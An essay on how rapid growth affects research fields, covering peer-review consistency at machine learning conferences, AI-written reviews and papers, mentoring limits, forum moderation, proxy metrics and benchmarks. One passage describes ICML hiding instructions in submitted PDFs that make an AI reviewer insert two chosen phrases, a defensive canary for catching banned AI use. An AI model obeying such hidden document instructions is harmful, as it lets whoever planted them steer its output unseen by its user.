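Each new researcher adds papers for other people to check, but can also check papers and, after some training, teach. Reviewing and mentoring could therefore grow as fast as a field's output if newcomers learn quickly and each person writes about as many papers as before. In machine learning, the number of reviewers has kept pace with the number of submissions, and their decisions were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014. More recently, AI systems have made papers much quicker to write, so output can grow even if the number of people able to judge it does not.

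### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees, which reviewed these papers independently. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

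The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports disagreement about 23 per cent of them.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | About 9,000 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
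| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 39% | 35% |

In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Their rate of disagreement was about a third lower than if they had accepted the same number of papers at random.

The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, or by about 27 per cent a year, which is close to the recent growth of technical AI safety staff. The conference's growth had no visible effect on consistency. But the 2014 sample was small, so the true rate of disagreement could have fallen by as much as ten percentage points or risen by as much as four.

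Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong. If both committees had chosen papers by the length of their reference lists, they would have agreed perfectly. Inexperienced reviewers might likewise agree because they look for the same superficial features, and neither experiment would have detected this. Some disagreement may be useful, because it gives an unusual paper a chance with a different set of reviewers.

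To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The reviewers' shared judgment of a paper had a variance of 1.28, their differences in leniency 0.24, and their individual opinions 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, those with higher scores received more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. If that is still true, reviewers can cope with many weak submissions as long as they have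 time to read them.

Nobody has published a similar experiment for the years since 2021, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated disagreement at ICLR, another of the main conferences, from its public review scores. It modelled how much reviewers' scores vary for the same paper, then simulated two committees judging each paper. The simulated disagreement showed no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, even though submissions rose from 489 to 11,663.

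With two reviewers per committee throughout, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, or five points over the period. Most of this increase vanished when Huang included withdrawn papers. The method is also known to underestimate disagreement. For NeurIPS 2021, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement among papers that received a final decision, while the experiment found 26.6 per cent. One reason is that Huang's data contain only final scores, which reviewers could change after seeing one another's opinions, so the model counts some of their convergence as agreement about quality.

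### Enough reviewers, but less experience

Submissions to the main conferences have continued to grow. ICML, one of these conferences, has not given an exact total for 2026, but it rejected 497 papers over breaches of its reviewing rules and said these were about 2 per cent of submissions, which implies a total of roughly 25,000.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
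|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 1.14 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.08 |
| ICML 2026 | Roughly 25,000 | – | – |

The number of submissions per reviewer has hardly changed in more than a decade. Conferences manage this partly by asking authors to review, so most papers add a reviewer to the pool. NeurIPS has also recruited area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of each paper, faster than submissions have grown. It had one area chair for every 18 submissions in 2014 and one for every 13 in 2025.

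These figures do not measure experience. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference had to rely more on self-nominated area chairs, so more of them were doing the job for the first time. New topics caused a separate problem, because even experienced reviewers may know little about a subject whose expert community is still forming. The program chairs believed growth had made reviewing noisier, but they offered no measurement.

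The chairs also reported that some reviewers raised their scores just to end long exchanges with authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair. The organisers worried about groups of authors who secretly agree to favour one another's papers, so they gave less weight to reviewers' requests for particular papers. They relied more on software to match papers with reviewers, which they thought had probably introduced other errors.

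In November 2025, someone exploited a security flaw during the ICLR 2026 discussion period and released the names of many authors and reviewers. The organisers received reports of threats and attempted collusion, reset the scores and assigned new area chairs (ICLR, 2026). Problems like these make it hard to tell how much growth contributes to a bad year for reviewing.

### When AI writes the reviews

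Reviewers can also save time by having AI write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected AI had written some reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR 2026 and asked for help on social media. Pangram, a company that makes software to detect AI-written text, then examined the conference's reviews. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram classed about 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

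ICLR ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated. It left the area chairs to judge the quality of those reviews, because a reviewer might have reached a sound judgement and used AI only to write it up.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, used at ICML. The conference let reviewers say whether they were willing to work without AI, and banned it only for people who had agreed. The organisers then hid instructions in every submitted PDF for an AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use the same pair by accident. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had promised not to use AI.

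Those reviews were about 1 per cent of the total, which includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI, so the share among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The method also catches only careless users who give the whole PDF to an AI system and copy out its answer. Agarwal and colleagues removed the reviews for breaking the rule and made no claim about their quality.

If AI systems could review as well as experts, conferences would no longer run short of reviewers. For now, a reviewer who passes on an AI system's opinion adds a report but no expert judgement. Two reviewers who use the same model may also make the same mistakes, so committees in a repeat of the NeurIPS experiment might agree more even if their decisions had become worse.

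### More papers without more people

AI has also changed how many papers each researcher writes. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million manuscripts on three preprint servers, which publish papers without peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author began to write with AI. After that point, authors posted about a third more papers than comparable authors on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on the other two servers, which cover biology and the social sciences. AI may not account for the whole difference, because some people may have started using it when they already had more results to write up.

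Kusumegi and colleagues also compared the complexity of a manuscript's writing with whether a journal or conference later published it. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers that people had written themselves, but a worse chance in papers written with AI. Reviewers used to be able to treat polished prose as a rough sign of care when deciding which papers deserved their time, and they have lost this shortcut just as there is more to read. AI also had benefits. The gains in output were especially large for researchers who probably didn't speak English as a first language, and authors who used AI cited a wider range of earlier work.

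AI-written text is most common where authors don't need to run experiments. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and in 2026 it required authors to write them substantially by themselves. Pangram's software splits a paper into passages of about 300 words and checks each one for AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) found that the software flagged every passage in 28.2 per cent of position paper submissions, up from 8.2 per cent the year before. In a sample from the track for datasets and evaluations, the share rose from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent.

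The figure of 28.2 per cent depends on the length of the passages. When the chairs used passages of about 100 words, the software flagged every passage in only 2.2 per cent of papers, but it was also worse at recognising entirely AI-generated text. The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 submissions outright and asked authors to prove that another 123 had followed the rule. They argued that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to do the checking that the authors should have done.

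Writing a paper can now cost far less than reviewing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist, an automated system, produces a complete paper for under $15, although many of the system's experiments fail. If a careful review takes four hours and each paper needs four reviews, reviewing that paper would take 16 hours of experts' time.

Growth strains reviewing most when a paper's authors can't review other papers in return. In about a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026, no author was on the list of reviewers. If every paper needs four reviews, the other papers' authors must supply five reviews for each paper of their own. If half of all submissions had no reviewer among their authors, that number would rise to eight.

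ICLR has responded with two limits for its 2027 conference. Each author may submit at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, and at most 20 papers in total. The second limit will have little direct effect, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it in 2026.

The first limit could do more. Around 40 per cent of the papers with no reviewer among their authors had authors who submitted several such papers. Those papers made up about 8 per cent of all submissions, and if they had all disappeared, growth at the pace of 2025–26 would have replaced them in about two months. ICLR expects the share of papers without a reviewer to be much higher in future, so the limit may matter more as a way to prevent that. Papers without a reviewer succeed half as often as the others, but some are excellent, and the limit could keep them out. It also gives newcomers a reason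 to offer authorship to an established researcher who has done none of the work.

Preprint servers face the same pressure even though they don't arrange peer review. In 2026 arXiv decided to cap how many papers an individual can submit. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) links this decision to the growth of low-quality work written with AI.

These limits assume that the number of papers has started to grow faster than the number of people, which it did not do in the past. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, found that between 1990 and 2012 the number of papers in a large computer science library grew by 9.3 per cent a year and the number of authors by 10.6 per cent. The number of established authors, whose publications spanned at least five years, grew as fast as the rest. Ten leading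 conferences grew by only about 4 per cent a year, so new conferences and workshops took most of the extra papers. A field growing at that pace can therefore go for decades without running short of experienced people.

### How fast can a field train newcomers?

If each experienced researcher can take on two newcomers a year, training takes two years, and nobody leaves, a field can double every year. For example, when it has 100 experienced researchers, it has 200 newcomers in their first year of training and 100 in their second. A year later, the 100 second-year newcomers have finished training, so there are 200 experienced researchers, who can take on 400 newcomers.

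Now suppose that 10 per cent of members leave each year, the rate that Price used for science. Let M be the number of experienced researchers this year and G the factor by which the field grows annually. In two years, the experienced researchers will be 90 per cent of those available next year, plus the 81 per cent of this year's newcomers who have stayed:

G²M = 0.9GM + 0.81 × 2M

Dividing by M gives G² = 0.9G + 1.62, so G is 1.8 and the field can grow by up to 80 per cent a year. Other assumptions give much lower limits.

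| Newcomers per experienced researcher each year | Maximum growth with two years' training | Maximum growth with five years' training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 46% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 10% |

If training takes two years, each experienced researcher in technical AI safety would have to take on one newcomer about every 21 months to sustain the field's recent growth of 26 per cent a year. This seems manageable if everyone helps. But if only a quarter of experienced researchers mentor anyone, and each of those takes on two people a year, the average is half a newcomer a year per experienced researcher. Mentoring could then support growth of at most 23 per cent a year, which is below the recent rate.

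A few well-known people can be overloaded even when the field as a whole has enough mentors, and this may have happened to the senior alignment researchers who complained about newcomers. Fellowships have since brought in more mentors, and MATS now has fewer than two fellows per mentor, down from more than four. That is an improvement only if the added mentors are about as good as the earlier ones, which the ratio doesn't measure.

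The number of safety papers at the main conferences has grown faster than any rate in the table, so the field couldn't have trained all their authors itself. Many learned to do research elsewhere in machine learning, so they may be technically skilled but know little about earlier work on alignment. A field that recruits this way can grow faster than its own mentors can train people, but the newcomers' habits and ideas about good research will come from the fields that trained them.

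Faster growth leaves a field with a smaller share of experienced members, even when the rate is sustainable. With the same exit rate and 26 per cent growth, about half the members have been in the field for at least two years. This share stays constant as long as the growth rate does, so reviewing and teaching can adapt. When growth suddenly speeds up, the share falls, and members who joined when fewer people were arriving have to review and teach the larger number of newcomers.

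AI could loosen or tighten these limits. An AI system that explains code and finds errors might let each mentor take on more newcomers. But Feng and Liu list weaker training among the likely downsides of handing research tasks to AI, since researchers have usually developed their judgement through routine work such as reading papers and fixing broken experiments. A student who hands that work to AI may produce papers sooner but take longer to become a useful mentor or reviewer.

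### Discussion after a surge

Informal discussion has no programme chairs to recruit more readers. At ten papers a week, someone could have read all the AI safety papers from the three main conferences of 2022 in five weeks, but the papers from 2025 would take nearly a year and a half. Readers have to skip most of what appears, and a forum's voting system and moderators partly determine what they miss.

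In 2021, none of the main topics on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that also carries every post from the Alignment Forum, accounted for more than 30 per cent of posts. AI posts rose sharply from April 2022, while the number on other topics stayed about the same, until AI often filled nearly the whole front page. *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by one of the site's team, attributes the surge to alarming essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the release of impressive new AI models, and training programmes whose graduates had begun to publish.

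The team worried that people with other interests would leave, and that newcomers who cared only about AI wouldn't learn the careful reasoning habits the site was meant to teach. Some readers did withdraw. One said there was too much AI content to read it all, so they read almost none. Because few posts cited earlier work, this reader couldn't tell whether an author had a new idea or had unknowingly repeated an old one. Another reader had hidden AI posts because they caused severe anxiety. But a member who had been there from the beginning came almost entirely for the AI discussion. These comments show how growth can drive people away, but not how many left or whether the average post got worse.

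Reddit, a site of thousands of separate discussion communities, provides better evidence about sudden growth. It used to subscribe new users automatically to a list of default communities, so when a community was added to the list, many people arrived who hadn't gone looking for it. In *Better When It Was Smaller?* (2017), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues used these additions as a natural experiment and analysed more than 45 million comments from ten communities before and after they joined the list.

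Average comment scores dipped at first but soon returned to or exceeded their earlier level. Complaints about low-quality content didn't become more frequent, and each community's language didn't become more like the rest of Reddit's. Communities with strong moderation had higher scores and fewer complaints. However, discussion became concentrated on a smaller share of posts. Chu and Evans found something similar in large research fields, where citations increasingly go to the same few papers.

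These results count against the idea that a rush of newcomers always ruins a discussion. But newcomers vote too, so scores could recover because the audience's taste has changed. Reddit also didn't choose its default communities at random, and it may have picked ones that were already well run.

For *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Charles Kiene and colleagues interviewed members of one such community, NoSleep, where people write horror stories and readers pretend that the stories are true. NoSleep absorbed a huge influx of newcomers without serious disruption. The researchers credited active, well-coordinated moderators, members who cared enough to enforce the rules themselves, and software that made violations easier to prevent or remove. But a newcomer can learn NoSleep's main rule in a minute, whereas learning to recognise a confused argument about alignment takes far longer,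 and established members may disagree about which arguments are confused.

LessWrong first tried to teach newcomers and steer readers' attention. It prepared a shorter introduction to its main essays, promoted older posts, and in January 2023 began to give posts about rationality and how the world works more prominence on the front page, where users could already raise or lower the ranking of any topic for themselves. In April 2023, after another wave of new users arrived to discuss AI, the moderators announced stricter standards. They began to reject more first posts and comments, published the rejected ones on a separate page, and limited how often people could post if other users had voted down their contributions.

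When LessWrong's team asked for feedback at the end of that year, some long-standing users said that weak posts about AI still received high scores. Others said they knew of no better place to discuss AI. The site had no comparison group like the one Lin and colleagues had, so it's hard to say whether the stricter rules improved discussion. The rules may also have turned away some newcomers with good but unfamiliar ideas, and counting the posts that got through wouldn't show that loss.

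## Does growth push researchers toward proxy metrics?

Competition can push researchers toward whatever earns them credit, and evidence from biology suggests that this lowers the quality of their work. There is much less evidence that growth is the cause. The usual argument, which fits the commenter's prediction about alignment, is that when a field attracts too many people for anyone to judge by reading their work, employers and funders count papers or citations instead. Researchers then learn to raise the count, even when slower or riskier work would contribute more.

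The argument could fail if evaluators still find time to read, or if researchers cannot raise the count without doing better work.

### From reading to counting

Growth gives hiring committees more applications to read, even if the number of jobs keeps pace with the number of candidates. Suppose a field has ten departments with one vacancy each, and 50 candidates who all apply to every department. Each committee has to read 50 applications. If the field becomes ten times larger, with 100 vacancies and 500 candidates, each candidate has the same chance of finding a job, but each committee has to read 500 applications. Its members are also less likely to know the candidates personally. One person spending half an hour on each of MATS's 2,210 applications for summer 2026 would need about 28 full-time weeks to read them all.

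Much of the evidence that evaluators count papers is anecdotal. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, quote the scientist Terry McGlynn, who had sat on several search committees and did not remember "anybody looking at anybody's papers". They also report that the evolutionary biologists hired in 2005 by the CNRS, France's national research agency, had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. Committees may have been counting papers, but they may also have been reading carefully and choosing from candidates who had published more because they had spent longer in temporary jobs.

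Researchers may rely on numbers even when they know the work. *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers* reports a survey in which researchers rated the quality of papers they had cited. Ratings rose with the impact figures they saw for the paper or its journal, but not with an arbitrary access code. The effect was small, and the figures and code together explained only 1.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Ratings may also have risen with the figures partly because better papers tend to have higher ones.

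### How careful laboratories lose out

Smaldino and McElreath wanted to know whether counting papers could damage a field even if nobody cheated or deliberately worked toward the count. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives, but also fewer studies. At each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability

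h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

If the hypothesis is true, the laboratory detects this with probability W, its power. If the hypothesis is false, the laboratory still gets a positive result with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and reject every negative one. The equations give the following output over 100 time steps for laboratories with different levels of effort.

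| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

In the model, the least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because reducing effort in the model doesn't reduce statistical power. But readers can't tell which eight of its 68 findings are true.

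After each time step, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. To choose the new laboratory's parent, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and picks the one that has earned the most from its publications. The new laboratory copies its parent's methods with occasional small changes, much as a student might take a supervisor's habits to a new job. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort change in this way, average effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature. This happened without any laboratory deciding to lower its standards, because careless laboratories left more successors.

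Replication did not solve the problem. In one version of the model, a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. Laboratories could also publish every replication, for half the credit of a new result. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1 to about 8 per cent, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, effort still fell, but more slowly. Most careless laboratories might do badly under such rules, but a few escape the penalty by luck, and those few have the longest publication lists and the most successors.

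This process needs competition but not growth, because the number of laboratories stays constant and each new one copies the most successful of ten. The effect of growth depends on whether jobs or candidates increase faster. If funders paid for many new laboratories, less productive researchers could probably start some of them, and the pressure to publish would ease. The pressure would increase if the number of candidates grew but the number of jobs didn't.

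The simulation also makes publications the only route to success. Smaldino and McElreath accept that real careers depend on other things, including the quality of a scientist's work and the respect of colleagues, and that these may be enough to keep standards high in some fields.

### The race to solve proteins

Scientists compete to be first as well as to publish often. Structural biologists, for example, work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Sometimes two teams work on the same protein at once. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the losers of such races received 21 per cent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

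A team that spends longer on a protein structure can produce a better one but is more likely to be beaten to publication. Important proteins probably attract more rivals, so we would expect scientists to rush work on them the most. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this prediction with 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the Protein Data Bank.

Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated how important each protein would have looked beforehand. They predicted how highly cited its structure would be after three years, using facts that scientists knew before starting work, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited a nearly identical structure by the time the first team's became public. The predictions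 explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank, but proteins with higher predictions attracted more races.

Quality is unusually easy to measure in this field. Hill and Stein combined scores for how much detail the experimental data contain, how well the finished model fits data the scientists had set aside, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible.

They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race (roughly 10 per cent compared with 6). Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical structure of a more important protein is better than only about a quarter of the structures of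 less important ones.

Adjusting for the size of the structure, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the difficulty of solving important proteins doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein also found that human proteins attracted more competition and had lower-quality structures than proteins from other organisms, even though they were slightly less complex. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same senior researcher, the gap was still about half a standard deviation, so it isn't mainly due to careless scientists choosing important proteins. The difference in speed, however, was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

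Their best comparison uses structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide range of proteins and care less about being first. Only 19 per cent of these groups' structures appeared in a published paper, compared with 83 per cent of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with importance in these groups than among other scientists, and the groups spent slightly longer on important proteins. If important proteins were just harder to solve, the groups' quality should have fallen as steeply as everyone else's.

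The groups also worked on smaller and less studied proteins than ordinary laboratories did, and on average they finished more than a year sooner, partly because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. Their higher average quality is therefore weak evidence about the effect of competition. The useful evidence is how differently the two kinds of scientist treated important proteins. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields, in which researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

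Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment to do so. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Structural biologists rushed their work even though its quality scores are public and hard to manipulate, because the credit went to whoever finished first. A good measure of quality may therefore have little effect if careers depend on something else.

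The study is about rivals working on the same protein, so it doesn't show that larger or faster-growing fields do worse work. A field can grow without more races if newcomers choose proteins that nobody else is studying, but even modest growth could lead to more rushed work if they all choose the most promising ones.

### Popular questions

When many teams study the same question, the published results can be unreliable even if every team is careful. Suppose several teams test the same false hypothesis and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. With one team, the chance that somebody finds support for the hypothesis is 5 per cent. With ten teams it is 40 per cent, and with 20 teams it is 64 per cent. If journals publish only positive results, readers will see any false positives but none of the correct negative results.

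Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, looked for this problem in research on which yeast proteins interact. They used software to collect more than 60,000 published statements about these interactions and checked them against large experiments that had tested nearly all possible pairs at once. The large experiments produce many errors, but they test popular and obscure proteins in the same way.

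Pfeiffer and Hoffmann found that individual statements were slightly less reliable when the proteins were popular, perhaps because scientists under pressure had adjusted their analyses until they got a positive result. The effect of repeated testing was about ten times larger. By their fitted equations, when both proteins go from one mention in the literature to ten, the chance that the large experiments confirm an individual statement falls from about 20 to 18 per cent, and the chance that they confirm an interaction supported by at least one published report falls from about 33 to 17 per cent.

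In a smaller set of statements that experts had selected, the effect on individual statements was about four times as strong, so the software may have understated the effect. But some interactions of popular proteins may be real and occur only under unusual conditions, so the large experiments would miss them. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge that this could account for part of the decline.

This problem arises mostly because many teams work on the same question and negative results go unpublished, so it depends on which questions newcomers choose, as the races in structural biology do. It also needs a different remedy from the problem of proxy metrics. Publishing negative results might fix it, but having hiring committees stop counting papers would not.

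Astronomers worry about popular topics for another reason. For *Reflexive Behaviour*, Heuritsch (2021) surveyed astronomers worldwide and received 3,509 responses, 2,011 of them complete. Respondents rated 18 questionable practices from 1 to 5 for how often they occurred and how much damage they did. Heuritsch multiplied each practice's two average ratings to get a score for total harm.

| Practice | Frequency | Damage | Total harm |
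|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a question only because it is "hot" | 3.9 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| Ignoring a question that could be important because it isn't "hot" | 3.4 | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| Interpreting data in a biased way | 3.1 | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Fabricating or falsifying data | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.1 |

Astronomers rated fabrication the most damaging of these practices when it happened, but they thought it was rare. They thought chasing hot topics was common, and they worried about its effect on the diversity of research. This ranking isn't quite fair, because respondents rated damage to diversity only for the two practices involving hot topics. For the others in the table, they rated damage to the validity of results. Secretive teams or inadequate supervision might also reduce diversity, but respondents had no chance to rate that effect.

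Heuritsch also found that astronomers who felt more pressure to publish reported seeing more misconduct. That pressure explained about 10 per cent of the variation in these reports. Postdocs felt more pressure than full professors, by about half a point on a five-point scale, as one would expect if competition for permanent jobs creates the pressure. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether the pressure increased as astronomy grew. Unhappy researchers may also notice more misconduct, or be more willing to report it.

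### Do inflated counts mean worse science?

Publication counts have risen. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, analysed databases of more than 120 million papers and argued that researchers had come to treat the usual measures of success as targets. Scientists who published their first paper in 1950 averaged 1.55 papers over their first ten years, while those who started in 2000 averaged 4.05. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.4 in 1900 to 4.5 in 2014, and the share of papers with self-citations more than doubled between 1950 and 2014.

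Journal rankings have also become less informative. In 2016, 51 per cent of journal papers appeared in journals ranked in the top quarter, because the rankings divide journals rather than papers into quarters, and highly ranked journals publish more papers. Publication in a "top-quartile" journal therefore places a paper only in about the top half of papers by journal rank.

These changes fit Goodhart's law, but they have other explanations. Scientists may work in larger teams because their problems need more kinds of expertise, and papers may be shorter because details have moved to online appendices. Fanelli and Larivière, whom Fire and Guestrin cite, followed more than 40,000 researchers and found that individual output, adjusted for the number of co-authors, had not risen overall and had mostly declined. Much of the increase in papers per person may therefore come from more people sharing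 credit for each paper. That makes a long publication list less impressive, but the research is not necessarily worse.

Fire and Guestrin also suspected that researchers were publishing more poor papers to lengthen their publication lists, because 72 per cent of papers from 2009, including news items and letters, had received no outside citations after five years. Among papers with at least five references, the figure was about 26 per cent, and the share of uncited papers had been falling over time. Longer reference lists could explain part of that fall, but the fall does not support the idea that more and more papers are worthless.

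Fire and Guestrin also found that by 2014, 46 per cent of papers in 30 leading journals had a last author, usually the senior one, who had already published in one of those journals. They think that editors with too many submissions may favour well-known names because they seem safer, which would make an author's reputation a proxy for the paper's quality. However, the number of people who have published in a leading journal rises every year, so the share of returning authors could increase even if editors ignored names.

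All these trends developed while science was growing, but the use of computers, the internet and formal evaluation was growing too. Fire and Guestrin did not test whether the measures became inflated sooner in faster-growing fields. That pattern would be better evidence that growth was responsible.

### Did psychology's p-values follow its growth?

The commenter gave cognitive psychology as an example of a field that had drifted toward a proxy, the p-value. If growth caused this drift, psychologists should have become more preoccupied with significant results as their field expanded.

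In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling published a survey of four psychology journals from the mid-1950s. Of the papers that used significance tests, 97 per cent reported a significant result. Sterling and two colleagues repeated the survey in 1995 and concluded that publication practices had not changed in 30 years. Psychology had become far larger by then, but the share of significant results was already so high in the first survey that it could hardly have risen.

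Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, shows a similar pattern. Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had very low power. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found an average power of 0.24 for detecting small effects, with no trend over time. Studies with such low power should often miss real effects, so a success rate of 97 per cent is implausible unless many failures went unpublished or researchers adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

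Psychology's later size therefore can't explain how the practice began, but its earlier growth rate might have contributed. Psychologists took up significance testing mainly in the 1940s and early 1950s, when the discipline was expanding after the Second World War. Membership of the American Psychological Association grew by about 8 per cent a year, from about 4,200 in 1945 to 30,800 in 1970, though many members were clinicians rather than researchers. A simple rule for deciding which results counted would have helped editors who no longer knew all their authors. But 8 per cent is close to the normal growth rate that Price calculated for science, and most sciences that grew that fast did not come to depend on p-values in the same way.

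Statistical power stayed low for half a century despite repeated warnings, as Smaldino and McElreath's model would predict. This may suggest that early habits are hard to change, so a field that rewards a poor measure while it is small may keep doing so after it has grown.

### Benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning is the clearest example of a fast-growing field that relies on a proxy metric. Its researchers compare methods by their scores on shared benchmark datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues found that communities working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. Many of these datasets had been made for other tasks. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

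The field was growing quickly in those years, so this result is consistent with growth making people rely on shared measures. It is also consistent with a few datasets being better, or with researchers having to use the same datasets as their rivals to get a paper accepted. The study did not compare periods of fast and slow growth.

Benchmarks seem to have come before the boom. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and David Peterson divide the history of AI into three periods. Until the late 1980s, researchers mostly explored their own ideas and relied on one another's judgement. Progress disappointed their funders, and money became scarce. The American government then steered the field toward tasks with military or commercial uses, and toward benchmarks to measure progress on them. The third period began when deep learning proved extremely good at raising benchmark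 scores.

AI researchers therefore adopted benchmarks as their proxy when the field was short of money, because funders no longer trusted experts' opinions. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks then helped the field grow, because newcomers could see what to do and whether they had done it. The commenter predicted the reverse order, with growth first and metrics second.

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks sped up progress but also narrowed the field. A new approach usually scores worse than a mature one at first, so researchers have little reason to work on it for years. Making systems easier to explain or more energy-efficient also doesn't raise scores on a benchmark that measures only accuracy. Most researchers ended up building larger versions of the same kind of model. Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI topics plateaued, which fits this account.

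It is hard to say how much the field lost through this narrowing, because nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same money and talent. Concentrating on deep learning was an excellent choice, judging by what AI systems can now do.

A benchmark can still rank methods well after thousands of people have worked to raise their scores on it, even though Goodhart's law suggests the scores would become meaningless. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had long been the main benchmark for image recognition. The researchers made a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had overstated how accurate the models would be on new photographs. But models that had done better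 on the old test generally did better on the new one too. The benchmark could not show whether getting models to label photographs was a good use of so many people's time.

### When a shared measure helps newcomers

A shared benchmark can also help unusual ideas get past the rigid canon that Chu and Evans found in large fields, because a method with a much better score is hard to ignore even if its inventors are unknown or their approach is out of fashion. In 2012 most specialists in image recognition did not use neural networks. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the ImageNet competition, and it had an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

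A measure like this would be very useful to the hundreds of separate organisations Woods pictures, in the way that profit is useful to the commenter's start-ups. The groups could find out whose methods worked without having to know or trust one another, and newcomers could learn from their own scores without taking up a senior researcher's time.

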